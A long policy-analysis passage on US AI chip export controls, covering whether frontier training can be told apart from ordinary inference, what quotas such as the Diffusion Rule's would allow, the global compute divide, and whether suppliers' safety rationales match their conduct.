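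The dispute over legitimacy depends partly on whether suppliers have the technical means to separate frontier training from ordinary use. If they do not, every control on frontier training also restricts ordinary users such as hospitals.

### How the same chips do both jobs

A language model handles text in tokens, which average about three-quarters of an English word. To process one token, the chips perform about two operations, a multiplication and an addition, for each of the model's parameters. In training, they also work backwards through the model to find out how to adjust each parameter, which brings the total to about six operations per parameter. Training and inference (running the trained model) use the same kind of arithmetic, so a chip that trains models quickly can usually run them quickly too. Belfield therefore treats frontier training and large-scale inference as needing the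 same advanced chips.

Training and inference differ in how the chips work together. In a large training run, tens of thousands of chips work on one model and combine their adjustments to it every few seconds, so they need very fast connections and are usually at one site. Inference is easier to divide because each person's question can be answered independently, so an operator can run separate copies of a model in different cities.

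Inference also depends more on memory than training does. *Token economics* (2026) explains that to produce each token, a chip must fetch the model's weights and the stored results for the text so far from memory. Whichever is slower, fetching or arithmetic, limits the chip's speed.

An official could therefore look at the size of a cluster, the speed of its connections and the total number of chips, but none of these shows conclusively whether the cluster is used for frontier training. The largest models no longer fit on a few chips, so running them also takes many connected chips. When Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, estimated the world's capacity for inference in *Is a compute crunch coming?*, it assumed racks of 72 connected chips. Training now also includes a lot of inference, because developers teach a model to reason by having it attempt many problems and rewarding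 the successes. The size of any one cluster will matter less if engineers learn to train large models across distant sites, which Belfield says would weaken the case for his proposals.

### The small-order exception and other devices

The AI Diffusion Rule used quantity to separate frontier training from ordinary use. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *License Exception Low Processing Performance (LPP)*, a buyer could import chips totalling 26.9 million TPP a year, or 1,699 H100s, without a licence. A US government notice to exporters, *NEW BIS LICENSE TYPE C75*, describes such quantities as "well below the amount necessary to train the most advanced AI models". The description is fair. Belfield puts the training of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, at 2 × 10²⁵ operations. At 40% of their top speed, 1,699 H100s would need about 11 months to match that, and nearly five years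 to reach 10²⁶.

The exception also made it harder to build a large cluster from small orders. A parent company and its subsidiaries shared one limit, and the exception did not cover resale within the country. But unrelated buyers each had their own limit, so thirty universities and hospitals could together have imported 51,000 H100s in one year, slightly more than their country's three-year quota, without any of them counting against it.

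The White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) pointed out that the overwhelming majority of chip orders were small enough not to need a licence. But this counts orders rather than chips, and a single order for a national data centre, which would have needed a licence, can contain more chips than a thousand small orders.

The national quota was much cruder, because it would have counted all the chips licensed for a country, whether buyers put them in one cluster or in fifty hospitals. The total would not have shown officials whether anyone could carry out a frontier training run. Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* (2025) notes that less advanced chips such as Nvidia's H20 did not count towards the quota. This spared more ordinary use than the chips' lower performance might suggest. The H20 has about 15% of an H100's TPP, which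 makes it poor at training, but its slightly larger memory and higher memory bandwidth make it quite good at inference.

For rented compute, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *AI Diffusion Rule* (2025) came close to restricting only frontier training. Buyers in the 18 favoured countries who used their exemption had to promise not to rent the chips to companies from outside those countries for training controlled models, unless the US government agreed. The promise did not cover renting out chips to run models. Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* explains that controlled models were those with private weights that had taken more than 10²⁶ operations to train. The threshold was to rise as openly published models improved.

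The November 2026 rule's exemption for recommendation systems depends instead on what the software does. It is narrow, since a Chinese company that wanted the same compute for reading medical scans would not qualify. It also doesn't help Brazil or the four Asian countries, because the licence requirement for shipping chips to them has no such exemption.

The official purpose has widened too. In January 2025, the White House wanted to stop "countries of concern" from training advanced systems on American chips, while still permitting general uses "from telecommunications to banking". The Bureau of Industry and Security now wants to deny them compute they could use for "training or running" advanced models. For China, at least, the United States has largely stopped trying to separate frontier training from ordinary use.

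The small-order exception separated frontier training from ordinary use better than the quota did, but it seems to be gone. The November rule removed several of the Diffusion Rule's exceptions, and Morrison Foerster says the one for chip manufacturing survived but does not mention small orders. In early 2026, the Trump administration considered a simplified process for shipments of up to 1,000 GB300s, according to Tom's Hardware's *New Commerce Department AI export rules could be seismic change for CSPs*. That would be about 3,800 H100s by CSIS's comparison.

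### What 50,000 chips can do

The Diffusion Rule's quota shows how hard it is to set a number that stops frontier training and nothing else. An H100 can perform about 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so 50,000 of them can perform about 4.9 × 10¹⁹ a second. Chips rarely reach their top speed, so the table assumes 40% of it in training and 20% in inference, where chips spend more time waiting for data from memory.

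| Use of 50,000 H100s | Assumptions | Result |
|---|---|---|
| One training run | 90 days at 40% of top speed | 1.5 × 10²⁶ operations |
| Answering users | 20% of top speed; a model with 70 billion parameters; two operations per parameter for each token | 6 trillion tokens a day |
| The same, shared equally | 280 million people, about the population of Indonesia | 22,000 tokens per person per day |
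| AI agents doing office work | 5 million tokens per agent per day | 1.2 million agents |

In 2024, Belfield put the largest training runs at about 10²⁶ operations. The chips would pass that figure in about two months, so the training run would have been at the frontier then. Leading developers have since done larger runs, but in January 2025 the quota would not have stopped a government that put all its chips in one place from training at the frontier.

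The quota is generous for chat. If an ordinary request uses 8,000 tokens of input and 1,000 of output, as Epoch AI assumes, everyone in Indonesia could make two requests a day.

The quota is much tighter for agents, models that carry out a task over many steps. At each step an agent may reread its instructions, the relevant files and its own earlier work. Epoch AI's longest agentic request has 128,000 tokens of input and 1,000 of output, and an agent would reach 5 million tokens after 39 of these. Operators can store and reuse some results, which would somewhat reduce the chips' work. Under the same quota, 1.2 million agents would be one for every 230 people in Indonesia and nearly two per person in Luxembourg.

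These figures depend heavily on the model. DeepSeek V3, a Chinese model that anyone can download, has about 700 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for each token, according to *Token economics*. With a model like that, the chips could support almost twice as many agents. Using 8-bit numbers could double the total again, to more than 4 million.

The quota would support far fewer than 1.2 million agents if they used the best models. In October 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the memory shipped worldwide through 2027 could run between 33 million and 171 million agents at once if they used frontier models, or billions if they used efficient open ones. Even 171 million is only about 140 times the 1.2 million in the example, and the world has far more than 140 times as much compute as 50,000 H100s. The example's agents must therefore use models that need much less compute than frontier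 models. If Indonesian firms wanted the same agents as their American competitors, they could run only a small fraction of 1.2 million under the quota.

A quota that seemed ample when people mostly chatted with AI could therefore hold back an economy that uses agents. But the Diffusion Rule would have let a local company that passed American vetting buy up to 320,000 advanced chips over two years, outside the quota. On the same assumptions, 320,000 H100s would support nearly 8 million more agents. They could also complete a training run of almost 10²⁷ operations in 90 days, so the United States would have been relying on its vetting of the company, rather than a limit on chips, to restrict frontier training.

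### How much compute goes to frontier training

Published estimates differ on how compute is split between training and inference. *AI Sovereignty* (2026) estimates that training recently used nearly 70% of AI data-centre capacity and projects a shift towards inference over the next five to ten years. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) cites reports that inference took 60% of the energy Google used for machine learning between 2019 and 2021, and 65% of the energy used for Meta's language model in 2022. Capacity and energy are different measures, and the company figures are old.

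Spending by the leading developers is better evidence. Anthropic spent about $4.1 billion on training models in 2025. Epoch AI infers from the company's revenue and profit margin that it spent another $2.7 billion on inference, so training took about 60% of the total. But "training" here includes research, and most of the money does not pay for the final run that produces a model. Epoch AI found that final runs were a small share of spending on research and development compute at OpenAI and two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai.

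A general limit on chips probably restricts other uses more than it restricts frontier training. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that OpenAI used 10% to 15% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Adding Anthropic, xAI and the AI labs within Google and Meta probably still leaves the total under half. If all five divided their compute as Anthropic divided its spending, their research and development would use less than a third of the world's AI compute, and final training runs would use much less. This is a rough calculation, because the five companies differ and a dollar buys less useful computation for some work than for other work.

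The same evidence suggests that such a limit would not reliably stop training. Leading developers use a lot of compute on experiments to find out which ideas work. A developer further behind can learn from them and skip much of that work, leaving more of its compute for the final run. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* notes that DeepSeek came close to OpenAI on some tests with a fraction of the training compute.

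### Growing demand and falling costs

Demand for inference has risen as models have changed. Reasoning models work through a problem at length before they answer, and agents may do this at every step. Anthropic has sought more compute because demand for its models is growing rapidly, and OpenAI has committed about $50 billion to compute in 2026 (including research), roughly three times its 2025 budget, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*. *AI Compute Architecture and Evolution Trends* (2025) forecasts a far larger increase if billions of agents and robots are used across the economy.

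A fixed quota of chips should, however, support more use over time. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, expects the cost of any given capability to fall to about a tenth within roughly a year. Part of this comes from cheaper hardware, which does not help a country that has used up its quota. The rest comes from better methods, which Ball thinks improve efficiency by about 400% a year. At that rate, the chips that support 1.2 million agents this year would support about 6 million next year.

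That would relieve the shortage only for firms satisfied with what this year's models can do. A bank in Jakarta that competes with one in New York may need next year's model, which could use more compute for each task.

Better methods would let hospitals and banks do more with the same compute quota, but they would also reduce the compute needed for dangerous training. To prevent that training, officials would have to keep lowering the quota, which would take back some of what the hospitals and banks had gained.

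### When inference is the danger

Suppliers might not be satisfied even with a perfect way to tell training from inference, because a state that cannot train a frontier model could still do worrying things by running a good one at large scale. Ball points out that legal thresholds based on training compute would have missed the first reasoning models, which were plainly at the frontier. Developers had improved these models partly by letting them use more compute when answering.

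*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes training and inference as partial substitutes and puts the best split of compute between them at about even. It also explains that more inference compute could speed up AI research, since a laboratory with twice as much could run twice as many AI researchers or give each of them twice as long to think.

*TasteVal* (2026) provides some experimental support for this. It tests how well AI systems choose and interpret experiments in AI research, and scores them by how much further their choices stretch a given amount of compute. The researchers ran Anthropic's Opus 5.0 at low, medium and maximum reasoning effort. In a fourth version, they made the model keep working between experiments until it had produced 200,000 tokens or the current experiment had finished. The score rose with the amount of inference across all four versions. So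 some of the 1.2 million agents in the example could help build the next model instead of doing office work.

Supporters of the rivalry argument have a further reason to restrict inference. Hendrycks and colleagues expect a country's output to depend on how many chips it has to run agents. If so, much of a rival's advantage would come from ordinary use, and a supplier that wants to stay ahead has little reason to spare it. Restricting only frontier training could satisfy a supplier worried about catastrophe, if the danger lies in training, but not one that wants to limit another country's economic power.

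### Renting chips or using foreign models

Suppliers can reply that a state without chips can rent them or use models over the internet. This reply is stronger than it may sound. According to Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used*, Anthropic and OpenAI mostly rent their compute from cloud companies, so a Brazilian hospital that rents is in the same position as the companies whose models it uses.

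Renting also allows the narrower control that AI Frontiers recommended, because a cloud company knows how many chips each customer has connected and for how long. This could restrict ordinary use less than any quota would.

The comparison with OpenAI has limits, though. OpenAI can choose among several cloud companies and sue them in its own country's courts. A ministry in Jakarta has less protection, and the supplier's government could cut off its access. If demand for compute outgrows supply, a country that rents everything must also bid against much richer customers.

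The reply is weakest for Chinese companies, because the November 2026 rule also requires a licence to rent more than about 760 H100s to them. On the assumptions above, that many chips could support about 18,500 office agents but would take more than ten years to reach 10²⁶ operations. The threshold is therefore far lower than preventing frontier training requires.

The rule uses one technical difference between training and inference by adding data centres together only if they are linked. Training across several sites requires links, while an operator can spread inference over unconnected sites. But Morrison Foerster describes linked data centres as ones that share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole, and a large inference service may well do all of that.

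If countries like Brazil or Indonesia can keep renting compute at reasonable prices, that answers much of the complaint that restrictions hold back their development. Renting does less for a state that wants to build its own models.

### What would settle the question

The most useful finding would be whether inspectors on someone else's premises can tell a large training run from heavy inference without reading the customers' data. Belfield describes one proposal, in which an auditor sends cryptographic challenges to randomly chosen chips. A chip that fails to reply in time may be busy with an undeclared training run. But the auditor learns only whether the chip is in use, and a national data centre running many AI agents would be busy all day. Inspectors would need further evidence, such as the pattern of traffic between chips, which an operator might try to disguise.

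Researchers could test this at a site with tens of thousands of chips by having one team hide a training run among ordinary work and a team of inspectors try to find it. If the inspectors reliably succeeded at a reasonable cost, suppliers would have little safety reason to limit the total number of chips. They could sell Indonesia as many as it wanted, on condition that it admitted inspectors and did no frontier training. If the hidden run usually escaped notice, defenders of quotas could fairly say that counting chips was more dependable, though quotas would also harm ordinary use.

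A second experiment would show whether restricting training is enough. Researchers could give a model well below the frontier a hundred or a thousand times the usual inference compute and test whether it could do what governments fear, such as guiding someone through designing a pathogen. If it could, restricting training alone would leave much of the danger in place.

Developers could also publish how they use their compute. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) proposes that they report separate figures for training, experiments, internal inference and serving customers, and judges this fairly feasible because companies already track their compute closely. If serving customers remained by far the largest use of inference, excluded states could reasonably call inference ordinary use. That claim would be harder to defend if developers were using most of their inference to build their next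 models.

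## How unequal is access to compute, and do export controls widen the gap?

Excluded states often cite the compute divide, the very unequal distribution of AI compute among countries, as evidence of the harm that denial does. But a country may have few chips because a supplier refused to sell them, because nobody there could pay for them, or because local companies prefer to rent compute. Export controls are responsible only for the part of the gap that would not exist without them.

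### Where the chips are

AI supercomputers (large clusters of AI chips) located in the United States had about 75% of the total performance in Epoch AI's dataset in March 2025, and those in China had about 15%, according to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025). The American machines were equivalent to 850,000 H100 chips, the Chinese ones to 110,000, and those in the whole European Union to 50,000. The dataset covers only 10% to 20% of the world's AI supercomputers, so one new machine can noticeably change a country's share. Its compilers checked the national shares against other data and think they are broadly right.

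Three Oxford researchers, Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu, looked instead at where customers can rent AI chips. ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty* reports that they examined 225 cloud regions, each a cluster of large linked data centres, belonging to American, Chinese and European companies. They found AI chips in 132 regions, spread over 33 countries. Brazil was the only country in South America with any, and South Africa the only one in Africa. The researchers call 24 of the 33 countries the Compute North because they had chips good enough for training. The other nine, which had chips suited only to inference, are the Compute South. The rest of the world, which includes most countries, is a "Compute Desert" (*The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) restates these categories).

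The Oxford survey shows whether a country has AI chips for rent, but not how many. The United States had 26 of the regions and China 22, so the two countries look nearly equal. The survey also leaves out small local providers, and companies such as Meta that build clusters mainly for themselves.

The number of data centres in a country is an even cruder measure of its compute. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) counts 5,427 in the United States in 2025, more than ten times as many as in any other country. Germany comes second with 529, ahead of China with 449, although the supercomputer data give China more than twice as much AI compute as the whole EU. Stanford HAI warns that these counts ignore the size and computing capacity of each data centre.

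### Who controls them

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned over 70% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Google alone owned about a quarter of the world total. Chinese companies owned just over 5%, and everyone else, including other American companies such as xAI, owned less than a quarter. The concentration is growing. Epoch AI puts the five companies' share in early 2024 at 63%. These estimates count chips by owner, even if the chips are in another country or rented to someone else, so OpenAI hardly appears in them although it is one of the largest users. They also leave out smuggled chips.

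Control over a data centre also depends on which company operates it, because the company's home government can give it orders. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2026) examined 775 data-centre projects outside the United States and found that American companies operate 48% of them, weighted by investment. This is an initial estimate from public data, but it shows that a government can have a lot of compute on its soil without controlling it.

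Many governments are now paying for their own compute. The index in CNAS's *The Rise of Sovereign AI*, launched in April 2026 and updated in August, lists 184 government-backed AI projects. CNAS's *Sovereign AI’s Second Wave Is Coming Into View* (2026) counts 67 countries with such projects. The ten countries added to the index in 2026, including Ghana, Nepal and Paraguay, all have low or middle incomes. But the UAE and Japan account for nearly two-thirds of disclosed investment, and 40% of the countries have only one project.

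The index is better evidence of what governments want than of what they have, because its investment totals mix announced plans with money already spent. These projects also still leave governments subject to American export policy. Nvidia supplies the chips for 45% of the infrastructure projects, and CNAS finds it hard to imagine a project outside China that uses no American technology. For example, Oracle operates Abu Dhabi's "sovereign" AI cloud, which has more than 4,000 Nvidia chips.

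### Who uses AI

Microsoft (2026) estimates the share of people aged 15 to 64 who used a generative AI product in a given period. It adjusts the usage data its software collects for differences between countries in devices and internet access. The table combines its figures for 2025 with figures for early 2026, from Microsoft's *The state of global AI diffusion in 2026* (2026), and for the second quarter of 2026, from 凤凰网's *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%* (2026).

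| Period | Global North | Global South | Gap in percentage points | North's rate divided by South's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2025 | 22.9% | 13.1% | 9.8 | 1.75 |
| Second half of 2025 | 24.7% | 14.1% | 10.6 | 1.75 |
| First quarter of 2026 | 27.5% | 15.4% | 12.1 | 1.79 |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 28.8% | 16.2% | 12.6 | 1.78 |

Microsoft describes the gap as widening. That is true in percentage points, but the ratio has barely changed.

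The gap in AI use is also far smaller than the gap in chips, and it follows a different pattern. More than 70% of working-age people in the UAE use AI, as do 64% in Singapore. The figure is 33% in the United States, which has most of the world's compute, so people evidently don't need chips in their own country to use a chatbot.

But the measure counts someone who asks one question the same as someone who runs AI agents all day, so it is a poor guide to how much compute a country's economy uses. Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age population using selected generative AI tools* (2026) adds that the measure covers only certain websites and apps, leaves out AI built into other software, and is unreliable for Russia, Iran and parts of China.

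The Star's *AI use surges globally but rich-poor divide widens, Microsoft says* (2026) reports that Microsoft's researchers blame the gap in AI use on poor internet access, weak digital skills and a lack of electricity. Microsoft's *AI Diffusion Report* estimates that nearly four billion people lack the basics needed to use AI. Malawi and Laos also have lower rates of use than their incomes and internet access would predict, apparently because AI models work less well in their main languages. Chip controls have little to do with these obstacles.

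All these figures omit an important kind of access, renting chips in another country. An Indonesian company that rents chips in Virginia has compute, but counts by location credit those chips to the United States, and counts by ownership credit them to an American company.

### The gap before October 2022

The gap in access to compute is older than the current US chip controls, which began in October 2022. At the start of 2019, the United States had about 70% of the performance in the supercomputer dataset and China had about 20%. Their combined share of about 90% was the same in March 2025. This evidence is thin, but it suggests that the rest of the world had about a tenth of AI compute both before and after the controls began.

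China's share changed much more, rising to about 40% at the start of 2022 and then falling to 15%. The controls may have contributed to the fall, but the peak may not have been real, because the dataset includes a Chinese machine, Sunway OceanLight, with more than 100,000 processors that may not qualify as AI chips. American companies also began spending far more on chips after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, which would have reduced China's share even without the controls.

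Smuggling is better evidence that the controls hold China back, because companies have no reason to smuggle what they can buy legally. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* describes trade data consistent with more than $3 billion worth of chips reaching China illegally through Malaysia. China also can't yet make up the loss with its own chips. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026.

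Without the controls, Chinese companies would have bought many more American chips. CNAS describes chip production as a binding constraint in 2026, so those purchases would probably have left fewer chips for other buyers. The controls may therefore have slightly eased the shortage for buyers in Brazil or India, though the largest American companies were better placed to buy the chips that Chinese companies could not.

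### Comparing countries with and without controls

Several rich countries have little compute even though they have never faced these controls. Germany, Japan and France were leaders in traditional supercomputing, but Epoch AI finds that they now play marginal roles in AI. It attributes this to the rise of big technology companies, most of which are American.

Many poorer countries have also been free to buy AI chips. The United States never enforced the AI Diffusion Rule, and its other chip controls left out most of sub-Saharan Africa and, until November 2026, nearly all of South America. A company in Zambia or Chile could have ordered H100s without an American licence. Yet the Oxford researchers found no AI chips for rent in either country, and the first government compute projects in sub-Saharan Africa listed in the CNAS index, in Ghana and South Africa, launched only in 2026.

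Some controlled states still built compute quickly. The UAE is one of the two largest public investors in AI, even though exporters have needed licences to ship advanced chips there since October 2023. Malaysia, whose chip imports the Diffusion Rule would have capped, attracted billions of dollars for data centres.

These cases show that a country can keep building under a licence requirement, but the requirement may still slow it down. The UAE might have built faster without one, since G42 spent months negotiating for its chips. The United States also tends to impose controls where chips are already arriving in large numbers, so rapid building can itself prompt controls. The controls on China probably helped Malaysia by leading Chinese companies to rent chips in its data centres. The November 2026 rule restricts that business and may reverse the effect.

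The Diffusion Rule could have had an effect only through expectations. Some companies may have shelved projects in capped countries, and others may have hurried to import chips before the deadline. Governments may also have decided they needed their own compute. They started 51 projects in the second half of 2025, the most in any six months that CNAS has recorded. CNAS attributes the longer surge partly to anxiety about dependence, but the Diffusion Rule was only one of several causes of that anxiety.

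### Why cheap electricity is not enough

Data centres use a lot of electricity, so a poor country with cheap power might hope to sell compute to the rest of the world. *Cheap Energy Might Not Be Enough* (Lokshin, 2026), a World Bank working paper, examines why this rarely happens. Its model calculates the cost of producing compute in 85 countries from the prices of chips, electricity and buildings, corrected for energy subsidies. It then adds the costs of serving a foreign customer, including a charge for network delay and a "sovereignty premium" for the customer's distrust of the country.

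Chips make up about 90% of the cost of producing compute, and their price is the same worldwide. Production costs therefore differ by only 12% to 20% between countries, and small disadvantages can cancel out the benefit of cheap power.

Higher interest is one such disadvantage. If an operator in a developing country pays ten percentage points more for capital than a big cloud company in a rich country, each hour of a chip's time costs about $0.29 more. A rough check gives the same figure, since ten extra points on a $25,000 H100 come to $2,500 a year, spread over 8,760 hours. The added cost is roughly four times the difference in electricity costs among the twenty cheapest producers. Distrust is even more damaging. Once Lokshin includes it, the low-cost developing countries lose nearly all their potential exports to rich ones.

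Kyrgyzstan is the cheapest producer in the model, but it has just five megawatts of capacity and almost no foreign investment in data centres. Malaysia, India and Brazil attract the most investment among developing countries, although their costs are only average. Export controls may also hold Kyrgyzstan back, alongside finance and trust, because advanced chips for Central Asia have needed American licences since 2023. But Armenia has faced the same requirement since then, and a $4 billion project there is installing 50,000 of these chips.

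The model has limits as evidence about export controls. Its results depend on how large a sovereignty premium Lokshin assumes. It is about selling compute abroad, whereas a hospital in Bishkek that wants chips for its own patients doesn't need foreign customers to trust it. The model also assumes that every country can buy chips at one world price, so it is a poor guide to what happens when suppliers refuse to sell.

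Controls could still do harm through the costs Lokshin describes. He lists stable regulation, access to finance and good relations with buyers among the factors that decide where companies build. When the United States names Brazil as a diversion risk, lenders may charge Brazilian operators more. Because production costs are so close, even a small increase could send a project elsewhere.

### Adopting AI or owning the chips

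If finance is the main obstacle, poor countries may do better to use other people's compute than to buy their own. David Grigorian of the Center for Global Development, a Washington research institute, makes this case in *Developing Countries Can’t Afford to Buy Their Way Into the AI Race*. He argues that indebted governments have little money for AI industrial policies and often measure the full cost of those policies badly. He recommends that they improve governance and create conditions for businesses to use AI productively. On this view, being denied chips matters much less than it seems, at least for countries that could not have afforded many.

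The plan depends on continued access to foreign models, which the American order of June 2026 interrupted. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), in *Sovereign by necessity?*, explain that the developer, Anthropic, disabled the two models for everyone because it could not quickly separate foreign users from American ones. Customers in allied countries had no remedy under their contracts.

Woodward and Rogoyski recommend enough local or regional compute to run models, with open models as a fallback. They do not conclude that every country should try to train frontier models, which they think only a handful could do. Their recommendation still requires some chips, but far fewer than frontier training does, and it is compatible with most of what Grigorian wants.

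### The claim of no measurable harm

SIPRI reports that during the UN debates on peaceful uses, some governments argued there is no evidence that export controls measurably affect countries' economic development or access to advanced technology. They cited a correlation between adopting controls and trading in high technology, but it cannot prove that controls have no such effect, because the trade may come before the controls.

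Applied to AI chips, the same reasoning could lead to the absurd conclusion that American licence requirements help people use AI. The UAE has the highest rate of AI use in the world, and the United States has required licences for chip sales there since 2023. It has not required them for Zambia, where a far smaller share of people can get online at all. A correlation across such countries more likely arises because the United States mostly required licences for sales to countries that had the money to buy chips in bulk or close ties to China.

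A lack of evidence also means little until researchers have looked properly. They have used recent trade and company data on chips mainly to trace smuggling and ownership, which does not show what a Brazilian firm would have bought without a licence requirement.

The November 2026 rule allows a better test. In Brazil, local companies now need a licence and American-owned ones generally do not. Researchers could compare how many chips each group bought, and how long it waited for them, before and after 19 November. Both groups operate in the same economy and pay similar electricity prices, so the rule would probably explain any gap that opened after that date. The comparison would measure the harm to Brazilian data-centre companies better than the harm to Brazil as a whole, because those companies' customers could rent from the American ones instead.

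### Which states the controls hold back

Most governments would run out of money long before they reached any limit the United States has proposed. Filling the Diffusion Rule's default quota would have cost about $1.25 billion, but the public investment CNAS found rarely exceeds a few hundred million dollars per country outside the ten biggest spenders. The University of Cape Town's project for African researchers has an infrastructure grant of about $4.2 million, which would buy fewer than 170 H100s even if the university spent it all on chips.

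A national language model doesn't need a huge number of chips. South Korea's SK Telecom trained one with 519 billion parameters on at most 1,536 Nvidia H200s in about 73 days, according to CNAS. An H200 has the same total processing performance as an H100, so under the Diffusion Rule a company in a capped country could have imported that many in a year without a licence. The model is well below the frontier, but many governments say they want one like it.

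The quota would have mattered in countries with large private investors. In India, Reliance Industries plans a one-gigawatt data centre in Gujarat. Epoch AI estimates from the power supply that it could hold the equivalent of about 1.1 million H100s. That is 22 times the default quota, and more than three times what one vetted local company could have bought outside the quota. Malaysia and Brazil also attract enough investment for such limits to matter, and both now need American licences. This is likely to hurt them mainly through delay, uncertainty and a disadvantage against American companies. If officials approve most applications, these countries will keep building, but foreigners may own more of what they build.

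The Gulf states are in a similar position but have had more to bargain with. So far the controls have affected the terms on which they get chips more than whether they get them. China is the only large economy for which the evidence points clearly to a substantial loss of compute.

Most of the compute divide would therefore remain even if the United States lifted all its export controls. This weakens the claim that the controls cause the divide, but it does not help a supplier justify refusing to sell compute to a country like Brazil that would otherwise buy it.

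## Do the suppliers' reasons match their conduct?

Brazil might accept a licence requirement meant to keep dangerous AI from people who would misuse it, since that would protect Brazilians too. It has much less reason to accept one meant to keep American companies ahead. American officials have given both reasons. A foreign government can't see which one motivated them, but it can work out what rules each reason would lead to and compare those with the actual rules.

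### What each reason predicts

| | If the aim is everyone's safety | If the aim is to keep a rival behind |
|---|---|---|
| Who has to obey | The supplier's own developers as well, since their accidents would also harm others | Only foreigners |
| Who may buy | Anyone who guards the chips and accounts for them | Allies, whatever their conduct |
| Whether officials would lift the limit in exchange for something | No, because payment does not make a chip less dangerous | Yes, if the thing they get helps more in the rivalry |

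These predictions are imprecise. Allies often have better customs services, so a safety rule might favour them anyway. A supplier that cared only about its lead would not sell good chips to the rival at any price, so one that sells them for a fee probably also wants the money. American officials also use "national security" to mean keeping chips from the Chinese armed forces. That protects the United States and its allies, but a government that fears neither side may not think it benefits.

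### Stated aims

Until 2022 the United States tried to stay a couple of generations ahead of its competitors in chips. That September Jake Sullivan, then national security adviser, said this was no longer enough and called for a review of the policy of keeping a "relative" advantage (*Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan*, 2022). CSIS's *Seismic Shift* quotes his conclusion that in technologies such as advanced chips the country "must maintain as large of a lead as possible". CNAS's *The Illusion of Controls* (2023) points out that the first chip controls followed less than a month later. China could not satisfy that aim by behaving well, because the aim concerns how capable China is.

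The official reasons for the controls were narrower. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Releases Clarifications of Export Control Rules* (2024) cites military planning, radar, jamming and the surveillance of citizens. SIPRI observes that American officials defended the controls on military grounds and also spoke of using them to stay ahead.

The Trump administration has kept both reasons. The Bureau of Industry and Security justified the November 2026 rule by citing the danger of weapons of mass destruction and cyberattacks. When it announced the rule, the bureau also said it was committed to "promoting the global adoption of American technology".

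None of these statements is strong evidence of motive, and the government's conduct is better evidence. Officials who boast of a lead may be trying to win over Congress, and those who draft regulations have to cite security because American export control law and the WTO's exception both depend on it.

### Rules for American developers

The American chip controls do not limit what a company may train in the United States. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 did require developers to report their largest training runs and the results of their safety tests. President Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, a week after the Biden administration had announced the AI Diffusion Rule. That spring, Ball described AI as developing in the United States, and in much of the world, with very few rules made specifically for it.

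The Diffusion Rule's limits on sharing the weights of private models also fit the safety reason, but according to Morrison Foerster, the November 2026 rule removed the category that covered them.

A government can regulate its developers through other laws, so their omission from an export rule proves little by itself. But even the June 2026 order that barred foreigners from two of Anthropic's models did not stop the company from training more capable ones. On this point, the record fits rivalry better than safety, although the Biden administration's conduct came closer to the safety reason than its successor's.

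### Conduct and alliances

Neither alliances nor conduct alone explains who may buy under the Diffusion Rule, which put Poland and many other NATO members in the capped group. A rule based only on alliances would have exempted them, and one based only on conduct probably would have too, since the Carnegie Endowment saw little risk of smuggling there.

The White House said it had chosen the 18 favoured countries because they protected technology well and had technology industries "aligned with" American interests. A government subject to a chip quota could double it by aligning its export control, technology security and clean energy policies with Washington's. The clean energy condition looks like a favour asked in return for chips, because clean energy policy, unlike export controls and security, does not affect whether chips reach smugglers.

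Companies had a better chance to qualify by their conduct. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI* (2025) describes the rule's stated aim as giving access to buyers and countries willing to accept safety and security measures. A Polish data-centre company that met the American security standard could have bought far more chips than Poland's quota allowed.

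The November 2026 rule is stronger evidence that security is a motive. Its limits on serving Chinese customers apply to data centres in Britain and Japan as well as Malaysia. Singapore, where Megaspeed has its headquarters, needs licences even though it is a close American partner. The rule also exempts recommendation systems, which are some of Chinese companies' most profitable software. A government trying to hold those companies back in every business would be unlikely to exempt these systems.

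The exemption for companies with American parents weakens the suppliers' claim to be acting for security. It depends on nationality, so a Brazilian company cannot qualify by guarding its chips better. However, the reporting condition has some security value.

### The H20 and H200 sales

In April 2025 the Trump administration stopped Nvidia from selling China the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed to comply with earlier limits. The administration reversed the decision three months later (Becher, 2025, *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*). Nvidia and its competitor AMD agreed to give the US government 15% of the revenue from sales of such chips to China.

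In December 2025 President Trump allowed sales of the much more powerful H200 to vetted Chinese customers in exchange for a 25% share of the sales. *Trump initially demanded 50% of Nvidia's China chip sales, CEO says* (Cameron, 2026) reports that Jensen Huang told lawmakers a year later that Trump had asked for 50%, and that he had suggested 15% before accepting 25%. On the day Trump announced the decision, a court unsealed a federal investigation into the smuggling of H100s and H200s, according to *BIS H200 Export Policy Shift* (Introl, 2026).

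Defenders can describe the 25% as a tax on sales that officials had already judged safe, and the sales did come with security conditions. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) requires buyers to screen their own customers and keep unauthorised users from reaching the chips remotely. An independent American laboratory must also test samples from each shipment.

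Other conditions have little to do with danger. The exporter must certify that the sale will not delay any American customer's order or take factory capacity from chips meant for American users. Shipments of a given chip to China may not exceed half of what American customers have received, but this limit does not make the chips that reach China any safer. The bureau itself says the conditions should keep China's computing capabilities from exceeding those of the United States.

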